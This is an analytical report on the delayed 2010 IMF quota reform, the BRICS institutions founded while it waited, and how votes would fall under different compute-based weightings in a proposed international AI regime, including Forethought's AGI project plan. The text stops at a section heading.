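While waiting for the 2010 reform, the large emerging economies protested, lent the IMF more money, and founded two development banks and a reserve fund. It is hard to tell how far the delay explains the new institutions. Their voting rules offer some evidence of what the founders disliked about the IMF, because the founders could write those rules themselves.

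### Complaints about the delay, 2011 to 2015

BRICS leaders asked for quick completion of the reform in their Sanya Declaration of April 2011. In the Delhi Declaration of March 2012, they complained of slow progress and urged the IMF to keep to its timetable for the reform and the reviews due to follow. They also warned that the IMF's attempt to raise more money for lending would succeed only if all members were committed to the reform.

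In June 2012, even though the quota reform had not taken effect, China pledged the IMF $43 billion in credit lines, Brazil, India and Russia pledged $10 billion each, and South Africa pledged $2 billion. The five governments said they expected the reform in return, but they could not make Congress approve it.

Emerging economies then criticised the delay more sharply. In April 2014 the G-24 blamed it on the IMF's largest shareholder, without naming the country, and Brazil's finance minister, Guido Mantega, said that the IMF could not stay paralysed while it waited. That July the BRICS leaders' Fortaleza Declaration asked the IMF to prepare other options in case the reform was not in force by the end of the year. Their Ufa Declaration of July 2015 named the United States as responsible for the delay.

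### The demands of 2025 and 2026

The BRICS finance ministers and central bank governors agreed their most detailed position on IMF quota reform in Rio de Janeiro on 5 July 2025. BRICS leaders had jointly asked for larger shares for years, so the position was new in its detail, although TRT World called it the group's first unified position on the proposed reforms.

In the Rio text, BRICS (2025) accepts weighted voting, stating that quotas "should continue to play a determining role" in what members contribute and how many votes they have. It asks for larger quota shares for emerging and developing economies, protection for the poorest members, more basic votes, and a simple formula that takes account of GDP at purchasing power parity. It also asks members to consider adding a deputy managing director from a developing country, and calls the custom of having a European head the IMF anachronistic.

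In September 2026 the same officials repeated the demand for larger quota and voting shares and extended it to the World Bank, seeking a realignment to correct the "historic underrepresentation" of developing countries, according to The Indian Express' *BRICS finance ministers, central bank chiefs flag concerns on unilateral tariffs* (2026). Two days later the BRICS leaders' New Delhi Declaration also backed larger shares and called for the increases already agreed to take effect without further delay, according to NDTV Profit's *BRICS Summit* (2026).

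In April 2026, China's central bank openly criticised the lack of progress on IMF governance (Bretton Woods Project, *IMFC chair’s summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026*, 2026). Fernando Haddad, then Brazil's finance minister, presented the Rio text as a way to make the IMF more transparent and more representative of changes in the world economy (BRICS, *There is no individual solution to challenges of contemporary world*).

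The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, made two arguments at the New Delhi summit that support different voting rules. He said that the countries driving global growth should have a proper role in governing the world economy (Mohan, 2026, *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration as PM Modi pushes UNSC, financial reforms*), which supports votes that follow GDP. He also wanted a system in which "every nation has a voice" (quoted by NDTV Profit), which supports basic votes. The Rio text includes both demands.

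### Where their interests diverge

BRICS and the G-24 have differed over whose quota shares a realignment should protect. In spring 2025, the G-24 (2025) said the change should not come at the expense of emerging, developing or low-income countries. By October, the group wanted to protect the quota shares of all emerging and developing economies, according to its *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2025). The BRICS Rio text promises specific protection only to the poorest countries. Overlapping membership complicates the comparison, since Brazil, India, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran belong to both groups, while China attends the G-24 as an observer.

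If every developing country were guaranteed its current quota share, all of China's gain would have to come from the advanced economies. On the 2024 data, China and India together would need another 9.1 percentage points of quota share to reach their calculated shares. If no other emerging or developing economy gained or lost share, the advanced economies' share would fall from 61.6 to 52.5 percent, still a majority. If they split the loss in proportion to their quotas, the United States would have about 14.1 percent of the votes and lose its veto, so it would have a strong reason to refuse.

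The G-24's April 2026 communiqué dropped the broad guarantee, welcomed the Diriyah principles and asked for protection only for the poorest members. At the October 2026 meetings, the group's chairman, Nigerian finance minister Taiwo Oyedele, emphasized the most vulnerable economies, according to Komolafe's *G-24* (2026).

More basic votes would reduce the voting shares of the larger BRICS members. If basic votes made up 11 percent of the total, India's share would fall from 2.63 to 2.51 percent and Brazil's from 2.22 to 2.12 percent, while Ethiopia's would rise from 0.09 to 0.11 percent. The losses are small, which may be why the large members could agree to the idea. However, they gave no target and in effect asked only for an "appropriate" increase.

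BRICS and the G-24 also disagree about the World Bank. BRICS ministers oppose letting voluntary contributions have any influence on votes in multilateral development institutions. Iran made the same point about IMF quotas at the G-24 deputies' meeting in October 2026, according to Mehr News Agency's *تأکید ایران بر اصلاح نهادهای مالی بینالمللی و بازنگری سهمیهها*. But the G-24 supports the World Bank's existing formula, which rewards such contributions.

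Eight BRICS members together have enough IMF votes to block a quota increase that leaves shares unchanged, if they stay united. In the BRICS text, members hint at this by promising to "consider coordinating" so that the 17th review includes meaningful reform. They did not use that power against the 16th review, to which all five original members consented. Blocking an increase would leave the IMF more dependent on temporary loans from members, a dependence BRICS wants to reduce.

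### The banks and the reserve fund

The BRICS leaders first raised the idea of their own development bank in the Delhi Declaration of March 2012. They agreed to create it a year later and signed the founding treaty of the New Development Bank (NDB) in Fortaleza, Brazil, on 15 July 2014. They said that infrastructure and sustainable development lacked finance, and they described the bank as a supplement to existing lenders. The NDB is based in Shanghai and began with $50 billion of subscribed capital, of which $10 billion was payable in cash.

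On the same day, the BRICS countries signed the treaty for the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, a promise to lend one another up to $100 billion in a balance-of-payments crisis. The members' central banks keep the money until a member needs it. China committed $41 billion, Brazil, India and Russia $18 billion each, and South Africa $5 billion. It is the only one of the new institutions that offers this kind of crisis lending, as the IMF does.

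China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) during a visit to Indonesia in October 2013. He, too, said the aim was to build infrastructure, and also to improve links between Asian economies. The bank's treaty entered into force on 25 December 2015, a week after Congress approved the IMF reform. The bank opened in January 2016 with $100 billion of capital, a fifth of it payable in cash. Its 57 founding members included the United Kingdom, Germany and France, none of which was under-represented at the IMF.

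### Did the delay cause them?

Several people close to the events have said that the stalled reform contributed to the creation of new institutions. Paulo Nogueira Batista, who represented Brazil on the IMF's Executive Board and then became a vice-president of the New Development Bank (NDB), has attributed the BRICS initiatives largely to frustration with the IMF and the World Bank. In June 2015, former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke blamed Congress for encouraging China to set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). Both men were also advocates, Batista for the NDB and Bernanke for the reform.

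The dates only partly support the claim. BRICS leaders ordered a study of the NDB about six months before IMF members missed the target date for the 2010 reform. The leaders were already complaining about slow progress, so frustration could have contributed, but the long wait for Congress had barely begun. The AIIB proposal came a year after the missed deadline and fits the claim better.

Prompt approval would also have changed little. China would have had about 6 percent of the votes at the IMF several years earlier, but it would have gained nothing at the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank, which more closely resemble the two new banks. At the Asian Development Bank it had less than 6 percent of the votes, while Japan and the United States each had nearly 13 percent. Faster ratification in Washington seems unlikely to have satisfied a government that could have about a quarter of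 the votes in a bank it set up itself.

Unmet demand for infrastructure is a strong rival explanation. The Asian Development Bank and its research institute estimated in 2009 that Asia needed about $8 trillion of infrastructure between 2010 and 2020, far more than the existing development banks could lend. That shortfall helps explain why so many borrowers joined the AIIB, but not why China founded a new bank when it could have offered more capital to an existing one, unless that bank would have given it too little influence in return.

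China also had strategic and commercial reasons for creating the AIIB. Xi proposed the bank within weeks of launching the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of Chinese-financed ports, railways and roads. Chinese construction firms had spare capacity, and the government had almost $4 trillion of foreign reserves, much of it earning low returns. China would have had these motives under any IMF voting system, but it had more reason to build a separate institution if it could not expect to gain much influence in the existing ones.

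In *Angling for Influence* (2021), Tyler Pratt used data since 1944 to test the wider claim that states create new development banks when the old ones fail to adjust to shifts in power. He used the votes allocated at Bretton Woods to separate the effect of misaligned voting shares from other causes. He found that new banks were more likely when members' votes at existing institutions no longer matched their power. This is the best evidence that outdated shares matter, but it covers decades of misalignment and can't isolate the effect of the five-year delay in Congress.

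*Explaining Institutional Change* (Lipscy 2015) offers a reason why the response took the form of banks. It argues that an institution adjusts its voting shares more readily when dissatisfied members have good alternatives. The World Bank faces more competition than the IMF because development lending has many providers, while crisis lending depends on broad membership and large reserves. Later events fit this argument, since the two banks have lent regularly but the reserve arrangement made no loans in its first decade. Advanced chips probably resemble crisis lending, because few countries could create a rival supply.

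### Leaving, or adding another lender

None of the BRICS countries has left the IMF. Egypt and Ethiopia joined BRICS in January 2024, and both took IMF loans that year, an $8 billion programme for Egypt and $3.4 billion for Ethiopia. The BRICS reserve arrangement was not a substitute for either country. In May 2026, BRICS foreign ministers were still discussing how interested new members might join it, according to News On AIR (2026).

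The new banks have drawn some business away from the World Bank. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2023) found in *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank* that developing countries among the AIIB's founders agreed fewer infrastructure projects with the World Bank after the AIIB appeared. Borrowers can thus use an institution less without giving up their membership. The finding covers only the AIIB's early years, when much of its lending was for projects it financed jointly with older banks.

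The NDB's size also limits how far it can replace existing lenders. By 2025 it had approved about $40 billion of loans in total, roughly what the World Bank's main lending arm approves in a year. It borrows on international markets, so it needs investors' confidence. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the bank put new business in Russia on hold, even though Russia is a founder with as many votes as China.

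Developing countries often describe outdated quota shares as a threat to the IMF's legitimacy, and the G-24 (2024) called the 17th review crucial to that legitimacy. Their conduct suggests that they still accept the IMF's authority to lend and set conditions, whatever they think of how votes are allocated. They may also have few other places to borrow in a crisis, so their continued membership is weak evidence that they consider the system fair. Daily Excelsior's *BRICS finance chiefs push for deeper financial cooperation; IMF, World Bank reforms* (2026) concludes that the group wants to change the existing institutions from within. That fits the ministers' statements, although they also want a larger role for the New Development Bank (NDB).

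### The rules the founders wrote

The table compares the three institutions at their foundation.

| | NDB | Reserve arrangement | AIIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis of votes | Capital, in equal amounts for the five founders | Money committed | Capital |
| Votes divided equally among members | None | 5% of the total | 12% of the total |
| China's initial voting share | 20% | 39.95% | About 26% |
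| Requirement for major changes | Two-thirds of votes, including four of five founders | Consensus | 75% of votes and two-thirds of members |
| Can China block them alone? | No | Yes, as can any member | Yes |

The AIIB resembles the institutions its founders criticised. Its founding members allocated capital mainly by GDP, measured with the same blend of market rates and purchasing power as in the IMF formula, and reserved about three-quarters of it for regional members. Each founding member also received 600 extra votes. Capital increases, amendments and the choice of president need 75 percent of the votes, so China's 26 percent gives it a veto.

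Chinese officials said in 2015 that the veto was a by-product of the agreed formula and might disappear as new members joined. An increase of just over 4 percent in total votes would bring China's share below 25 percent. Membership has since grown to more than 100, but most newcomers bought few shares and China still has about 26 percent of the votes. Admitting a large economy such as Japan would probably require new capital, which China could block, much as the United States can block quota increases at the IMF.

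The five founders of the New Development Bank (NDB) have equal votes because they bought equal numbers of shares. The bank's treaty gives one vote per share, as in a company, and each founder bought $10 billion of shares. China could have paid for more, since its economy was larger than those of the other four combined. India reportedly insisted on equality, which protected it from Chinese control. Major decisions need the support of four founders, and no founder has a veto alone.

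The founders were less generous to later members. The five had objected to privileges dating from 1944, but they wrote permanent privileges for themselves into their own bank's treaty. It keeps their joint voting share at 55 percent or more and limits any newcomer to 7 percent, however large its economy. If the founders bought no further shares, other countries could subscribe about $41 billion before the founders' share fell to 55 percent. Removing either limit would require the consent of four founders.

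In the reserve arrangement, the members divide 5 percent of the votes equally and the rest by commitment, almost exactly as at the IMF. A simple majority of the lenders' votes can approve a loan, and the borrower does not vote on its own request. If India applied for a loan, China would have 48.8 percent of the remaining votes, and Brazil, Russia and South Africa together 51.2 percent. China could therefore approve the loan with any one partner, but the other three together could outvote it.

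The members also tied 70 percent of each country's borrowing limit to an IMF programme. India can borrow up to $18 billion, but only $5.4 billion of it without one. The Chiang Mai Initiative, a similar arrangement among East Asian countries, already had such a link. This link saves lenders from imposing conditions on a neighbour themselves and gives them some assurance of repayment. But a country seeking to avoid the IMF would lose access to most of the money.

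### Weighting itself, or outdated weights?

Most of this evidence suggests that the large emerging economies object mainly to outdated weights. They want the IMF to remain quota-based, and they also linked votes to money when they wrote their own rules. The NDB is a partial exception, since its founders were willing to forgo extra votes for larger contributions, but only among the five of them and not for countries that joined later.

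For the poorest countries, the problem is the weighting by economic size itself. Updating the figures more often would not help them, since the present formula would cut sub-Saharan Africa's quota share. They cannot afford to found their own bank, and the new banks also give them few votes.

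## Who would hold the votes under each measure of compute

Taiwan, the Netherlands or the United States could hold most of the votes in a compute regime, depending on which stage of the supply chain its founders chose to count. The choice of measure matters far more here than at the IMF, where members argue over formulas that would move most quota shares by a few percentage points at most, because one country can have nearly all of one stage of the chip supply chain and almost none of the next.

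The founders would also have to decide whether a factory counts for the country where it stands or the one where its owner is headquartered. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records both for 47 countries and territories. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Switzerland's territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of link proves that a government controls the activity. This weakens the government's claim to votes based on that activity.

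### Fabrication, design and lithography

TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Votes weighted by leading-edge fabrication would therefore go mostly to Taiwan. Counted by location, Taiwan's share would be somewhat lower than TSMC's, because TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona.

A broader definition of fabrication would spread the votes. Marketplace's *Semiconductor imports and exports have been rising all year* (2026) reports an estimate by the market research firm IDC that the United States makes about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors. That figure covers far more than leading AI chips, including specialty chips for cars and communications and some types of memory.

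Votes weighted by chip design would go mostly to the United States. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Marketplace that almost all the leading designers are there and that they often keep most of the profit on a chip made elsewhere. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI. Much of the data on national shares comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Its *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, a leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. These figures suggest that American firms design more than 90 percent of new capacity.

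Design revenue would be harder to use than capacity. Google designs chips largely for its own data centres, so much of that work never appears as chip sales. Multinational companies also often book revenue in low-tax countries where they do little of the work.

The Netherlands would have all the votes if the founders counted only extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, since the Dutch company ASML is the only seller. Including older types of machine would give Japan a share, through Nikon and Canon. Germany and the United States could also claim credit for ASML's machines, since the German firm Zeiss makes the optics and a plant in California makes the light sources. No other founder would join a body in which one member held every vote, so lithography could only be part of a wider formula.

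### Where the compute is

Epoch AI has published two estimates of where AI compute is located. The earlier one uses a list of GPU clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the clusters' combined performance and China had 15 percent. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a note by the bank MUFG that cites Epoch AI, puts the European Union below 5 percent and all other countries together at 5 percent.

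The newer estimate, from October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production. It puts 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference between their figures for China does not show that China's share fell.

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the cluster data as a lower bound on China's compute, since the list contains only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The 15 percent estimate of China's share could still be too high or too low, because it also depends on how much compute the list misses elsewhere.

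Customs records also contain errors. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If votes depended on these records, governments would have another reason to misreport.

Weighting votes by the number of data centres would be simpler, and would give the most votes to the United States, which has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country. But it would count a small server hall the same as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times the estimated AI computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia.

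The founders would also have to choose a unit. Between 2022 and June 2026 China received an estimated 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 percent of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch's data. Counting chips instead of computing power would nearly double China's votes. Researchers usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's seventh-generation AI chips count as 2.3 million H100s. This conversion leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how much useful work a cluster can do.

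### Who owns it and who uses it

Governments own little of this compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. The US share by owner must be higher, since other American firms own chips too. An IMF quota is public money that a legislature can vote to commit, but if votes followed ownership of compute, Amazon could change the balance of voting power between governments by placing a large order for chips.

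Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases these estimates on each chip maker's total sales, which it assigns to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The headline numbers are medians from simulations, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A significant minority of the compute belongs to an unspecified "Other" group. Chips can also take weeks or months to go into service after the maker records the sale, and some data centres have several owners.

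The ownership data leave out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered that way through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a Chinese total of roughly 2 million. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12 percent, with a range of 9 to 17 percent across the smuggling estimates. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes China's share to be about 11 percent, measured by the chips' electrical power rather than in H100-equivalents.

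To earn votes for smuggled chips, China would have to declare them, which would expose the dealers who supplied them. An independent estimate might avoid that problem. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that China has obtained by any route, and a companion article estimates the total from the compute that Chinese firms need to train and run their models. Neither method is precise enough to settle a close vote.

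Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the compute. Epoch AI counts rented chips for the cloud company that owns them, so chips that a French firm rents from Microsoft count toward the American total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it either, because many systems are available remotely.

Chinese firms rent a large amount of compute abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that about 24 percent of China's compute would come from data centres abroad by the end of the year, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. It called this compute hard to measure, because cloud companies rarely reveal who their customers are or how much each one uses, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). If China has 10 percent of world compute on its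 own soil and rents 24 percent of what it uses, its share by use is

$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.24} \approx 13.2\%$$

An American company's data centre in Malaysia, rented to a Chinese developer, would count for Malaysia by location, for the United States by ownership and for China by use. Measuring use would require cloud companies to disclose their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides the main public data on use, but it covers five leading developers and leaves out most countries.

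### Chips bought

The United States would hold even more votes if they were based on recent purchases of compute rather than installed compute. It received about 78 percent of the new AI compute supplied in the first half of 2026, Banyan Hill reports.

Customs data on processor imports put Hong Kong first instead. In 2023 it received 20 percent of them by value, mainland China 17 percent and the United States only 5 percent, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026). This is probably because processors go to Asian factories, which build them into phones, computers and servers, and the United States imports the finished machines. Hong Kong also re-exports much of what it buys. The customs code covers all processors, and World Trade Atlas warns that such codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary ones.

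Members would also have to decide whether a chip counts as purchased when it is ordered or when it is delivered. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the US government approved the export to China of 879,868 AI chips out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell between December 2025 and May 2026. Several of the largest approved orders were still listed as not shipped. Counting orders would give China far more votes than counting deliveries, and if deliveries counted, the United States could hold down China's votes by refusing licences.

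The table sets out the shares under each measure. The design figure is the inference explained above.

| Measure | Largest share | Other shares | Coverage and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabrication, by location | Taiwan, nearly all | United States, small | Comes from TSMC's share as a company; its foreign plants lower Taiwan's figure |
| AI chip design | United States, probably over 90% | China, a few percent | Counts capacity, since design revenue is hard to assign to countries |
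| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands, 100% | None | One seller; older machines would add Japan |
| Installed compute by location, May 2025 | United States, about 75% | China 15%, EU under 5%, others 5% | Known clusters only; incomplete for China |
| Compute supplied by location, 2022 to June 2026 | United States, 72% | China, just under 10% | Customs and production estimates; smuggling distorts the records |
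| Installed compute by owner, end of 2025 | United States, at least 71% | China, about 9 to 17% | Chinese range depends on smuggled chips |
| New compute, first half of 2026 | United States, 78% | | Same customs method, shorter period |
| Processor imports by value, 2023 | Hong Kong, 20% | China 17%, United States 5% | Includes processors of every kind |

Countries without large chip or cloud companies would have few votes under almost any of these measures. According to a Hindi-language explainer from the news outlet ABP Live, India has about 1.6 percent of world compute. By comparison, it has 2.63 percent of the votes at the IMF.

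### From blocking decisions to making them

The United States can block a quota change at the IMF, but its 16.49 percent of the votes is only about a third of what it would need to pass an ordinary decision alone. If votes were weighted by installed compute, it would have 72 or 75 percent and could pass every ordinary decision alone. The other members' votes could never change the result of these decisions, as was the case for Luxembourg in the early Council of Ministers. The United States would have 100 percent of the power over them, as measured by the Banzhaf index.

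Special majorities would limit American control, but the outcome could depend on small errors in the data. If the regime copied the IMF's basic votes, at 5.5 percent of the total, and required 70 percent for some decisions, the United States could pass them alone with 75 percent of installed compute, which would give it 70.9 percent of the votes. With 72 percent of compute, it would have 68.1 percent of the votes and would need a partner. If other decisions required 85 percent, China could veto them with 17 percent of compute but not with 12 percent. Whether it had a veto would depend on how many smuggled chips the members believed it had.

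The founders could combine several measures, as the IMF's formula does. As an illustration, suppose they gave a quarter of the weight each to fabrication, design, lithography and installed compute. Assume that Taiwan has all of the fabrication and the Netherlands all of the lithography, while the United States has 90 percent of design and 72 percent of installed compute. The American share would be

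$$\frac{0 + 90 + 0 + 72}{4} = 40.5\%$$

The United States would have 40.5 percent of the votes, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have 25 percent each, and all other members would share 9.5 percent. The United States could pass an ordinary decision with the support of either Taiwan or the Netherlands. Those two together would have exactly half of the votes, so they would need one more member to pass anything the United States opposed.

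This balance depends on Taiwan being a member. Without Taiwan's votes, the United States would have 40.5 of the remaining 75, or 54 percent, and could again decide alone.

### Taiwan's place

Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. It has no seat in the United Nations, the IMF or the World Bank. International trade statistics often list its exports under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), as World Trade Atlas notes, so Taiwan may not appear by name even in the data for a fabrication measure.

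Some economic organisations include Taiwan. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits customs territories as well as states, and Taiwan joined in January 2002, three weeks after China. It uses the name Chinese Taipei there and in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum of Pacific economies. It also belongs to the Asian Development Bank, which includes China and weights votes by capital.

These precedents show that China can accept Taiwan in an economic body under another name. But Taiwan has only a small share of the votes at the Asian Development Bank, whereas it would have the most votes in a compute regime that weighted them by fabrication. China would have far more reason to object to a body in which Taiwan could outvote it, especially if that body decided who may buy chips.

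Assigning Taiwan's fabrication to another member would be no easier. China could claim the votes because it claims the island, but the United States would be very unlikely to accept that. Leaving fabrication out of the formula would avoid the dispute but remove one of the few measures that do not favour the United States.

### The Forethought plan

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research group Forethought in January 2026, contains an unusually detailed voting plan. It proposes an international organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The organisation would also regulate compute. Members would need its approval to train a model with more than $10^{27}$ computing operations, and membership would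 include the right to buy the most advanced chips.

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence with one another, and the other four are essential to the chip supply chain. Members would buy equity in the project, and their votes would depend on how much they held. The plan resembles the IMF more than a count of chips does, because a state would have to commit money to earn votes.

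| Holder | Share of equity (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders together | 15 |
| All states in good standing | 10 |
| Open sale to other members, companies and individuals | 23 |

States are in good standing if they have not trained large models without permission or attacked member countries. They would split half of their 10 percent equally and the other half by population. The 23 percent would go on sale in stages, and only governments would get votes for what they bought.

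Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. According to the plan's summary, major decisions would need both two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four founders, including the four that control parts of the chip supply chain, could block a major decision.

The draft treaty in the plan's appendix contains only the first test. That omission matters if companies buy the equity on open sale, because their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would still have votes, and the US share of these would be

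$$\frac{52}{77} \approx 67.5\%$$

which is just above two-thirds. The United States could then make major decisions alone. Under the draft treaty these include deploying a model, enforcing the rules, deciding whether a state is in good standing and amending the treaty itself. If the founders' test also applied, it would still need five other founders.

The result depends on who buys the equity. The United States would reach two-thirds of the votes only if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points, so governments could prevent it by buying slightly more than one point in total. However, the 23 percent would go on sale in stages, and none of it would have votes before the first sale. The United States would therefore begin with 67.5 percent of the votes, already above two-thirds, unless the treaty counted unsold equity in the total.

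Measuring the threshold against all equity, whether or not it carried votes, would remove the problem. The IMF similarly measures its special majorities against total voting power. Under this rule, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points for a major decision. The other founders' 15 percent would be barely enough, and only if all eight agreed.

The 10 percent set aside for states in good standing may bring them little influence. The plan limits the board of governors to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment in the project, and equity received as a benefit may not count as investment. Even if it did, India would still fall short, with about 0.9 percent, assuming it has 18 percent of the world's population and every country takes part. If these states had no votes and companies bought all the equity on open sale, the US share would rise to 52 of 67, or 77.6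 percent.

Taiwan would not be a founder, so it would not have a founder's vote. The plan leaves it out to make Chinese participation more likely, though China might still never join. China would not be a founder either, on the presumption that the United States would refuse. Taiwan could invest as Chinese Taipei and might get cheaper equity in return for providing chip factories. Leaving Taiwan out as a founder fits poorly with the reason for including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which is their "hard power" in AI development, because Taiwan probably has more of it than any of them.

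### The author's admission and defence

The author accepts that his founding group is unrepresentative and "unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries some control over AGI. His defence assumes that the project cannot succeed without the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. He thinks the most likely alternative is American domination without any such organisation.

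The plan would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, a concession compared with its 72 percent share of compute. But any share above half gives full control of ordinary decisions, so the concession matters only when a decision needs more than a simple majority. The founders' test is therefore the most valuable part of the offer to other countries, and the draft treaty omits it.

The assumption about what the United States would accept is open to challenge. At Bretton Woods it accepted about a third of the votes, although it was the only large creditor, because it wanted other countries to take part in the new monetary system. But it may think that it can develop advanced AI without them. The plan lists ways for other countries to pressure it, such as withholding lithography machines or chips, supplying them to China, or starting a rival project. If those threats were credible, the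 other eight founders could ask for more than 15 percent. The author also suggests that they form a coalition before negotiating.

The plan puts half of the project's compute in the United States, and votes alone would not stop the country from seizing data centres on its own territory, so the plan adds physical safeguards. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt its models and split them among the founders, so that using a model would require two-thirds of the founders to cooperate. In a footnote, the author concedes that the United States might reject the switches. He suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them if others broke the agreement.

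He describes the plan as work in progress, expects many details to be wrong, and has become more hesitant about an international AGI project since he first wrote it. These caveats are a good reason not to read much into the exact figures or the difference between his summary and his draft treaty. A government would still examine such differences before signing, because they determine whether the United States could change the treaty alone.

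### Rules in other proposals

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* remarks that most plans on this scale stay very high-level. A companion note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, favours fixed voting power for each country in a coalition of democracies, and rejects both one country, one vote and one person, one vote. The founders would negotiate the votes directly, as IMF members negotiate their actual quota shares, instead of tying them to chips or compute. They would agree on definitive arrangements later.

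The Forethought plan takes much of its structure from Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Intelsat members' votes were based on how much they used the system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Intelsat ran its own satellite network, but a compute regime would have to get usage figures from private cloud companies, which seldom publish them.

Membership can matter as much as the voting rule. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If a coalition of democracies weighted votes by installed compute, excluding China alone would raise the American share of votes from 72 to about 80 percent. The United States could then pass decisions without the other members' consent unless the threshold was above 80 percent.

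## Would compute weights entrench suppliers?

An IMF member with a veto can keep its voting share by blocking any revision. In a compute regime, supplier states could also keep theirs by deciding who receives new chips. Frequent updates would address only the blocked revisions. Even if a regime recalculated its weights every year, they might not change, because the new chips could have gone to the members that already had the most votes.

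### When the regime affects what it measures

The IMF's loans and advice may affect how fast a country grows, but its board cannot allocate GDP among members. A member's quota does affect one input to the quota formula, because members receive SDRs in proportion to their quotas and those SDRs count as reserves. The effect is small, since reserves carry little weight in the formula and SDRs are a small part of reserves.

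A body that licensed chip exports would have far more influence over its own voting weights than the IMF does. If votes followed installed compute, granting or refusing a licence would raise or limit the buyer's future votes. Members' voting power over new allocations would therefore depend on earlier ones.

A simple model, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that a bloc of supplier states has 75 percent of the world's compute and therefore 75 percent of the votes. The world's stock of compute grows by a factor $G$ each year, and the bloc receives a fraction $f$ of the new chips. Its share $s$ then becomes

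$$s' = \frac{s + (G-1)f}{G}, \qquad s' - f = \frac{s - f}{G}$$

The arithmetic is the same as for a selective quota increase at the IMF, with chips in place of SDRs. The table sets $G$ at 2.5, close to current growth.

| How new chips are divided | Start (%) | Year 1 (%) | Year 2 (%) | Year 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the bloc | 75 | 90 | 96 | 98.4 |
| In proportion to current votes | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
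| Half by votes, half split evenly between the bloc and the rest | 75 | 67.5 | 62.3 | 58.6 |
| Split evenly between the bloc and the rest | 75 | 60 | 54 | 51.6 |

If new chips are allocated in proportion to current votes, the bloc keeps 75 percent of the votes however fast the stock grows. If it gets half of the new chips, it loses most of its lead within two years. With 75 percent of the votes, it could also award itself every new chip, unless the rules required votes from outside the bloc. It would be unlikely to do so, since its companies make money by selling abroad.

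Now suppose that the bloc gets half of the new chips but the founders have frozen the votes at their original level. After three years the bloc would hold 51.6 percent of compute, but its share of the votes would be 23.4 percentage points higher. It could still pass decisions requiring 70 percent on its own, although its share of compute would support only a simple majority. If updating the votes required 85 percent, as changing quotas does at the IMF, the bloc could block the update. It could do so even if its votes matched its compute, because 51.6 percent is far more than the 15 percent needed for a veto.

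The model leaves out basic votes and the retirement of old chips. Retirement would make shares change faster, because the oldest chips gave the bloc its lead.

### How fast the shares could move

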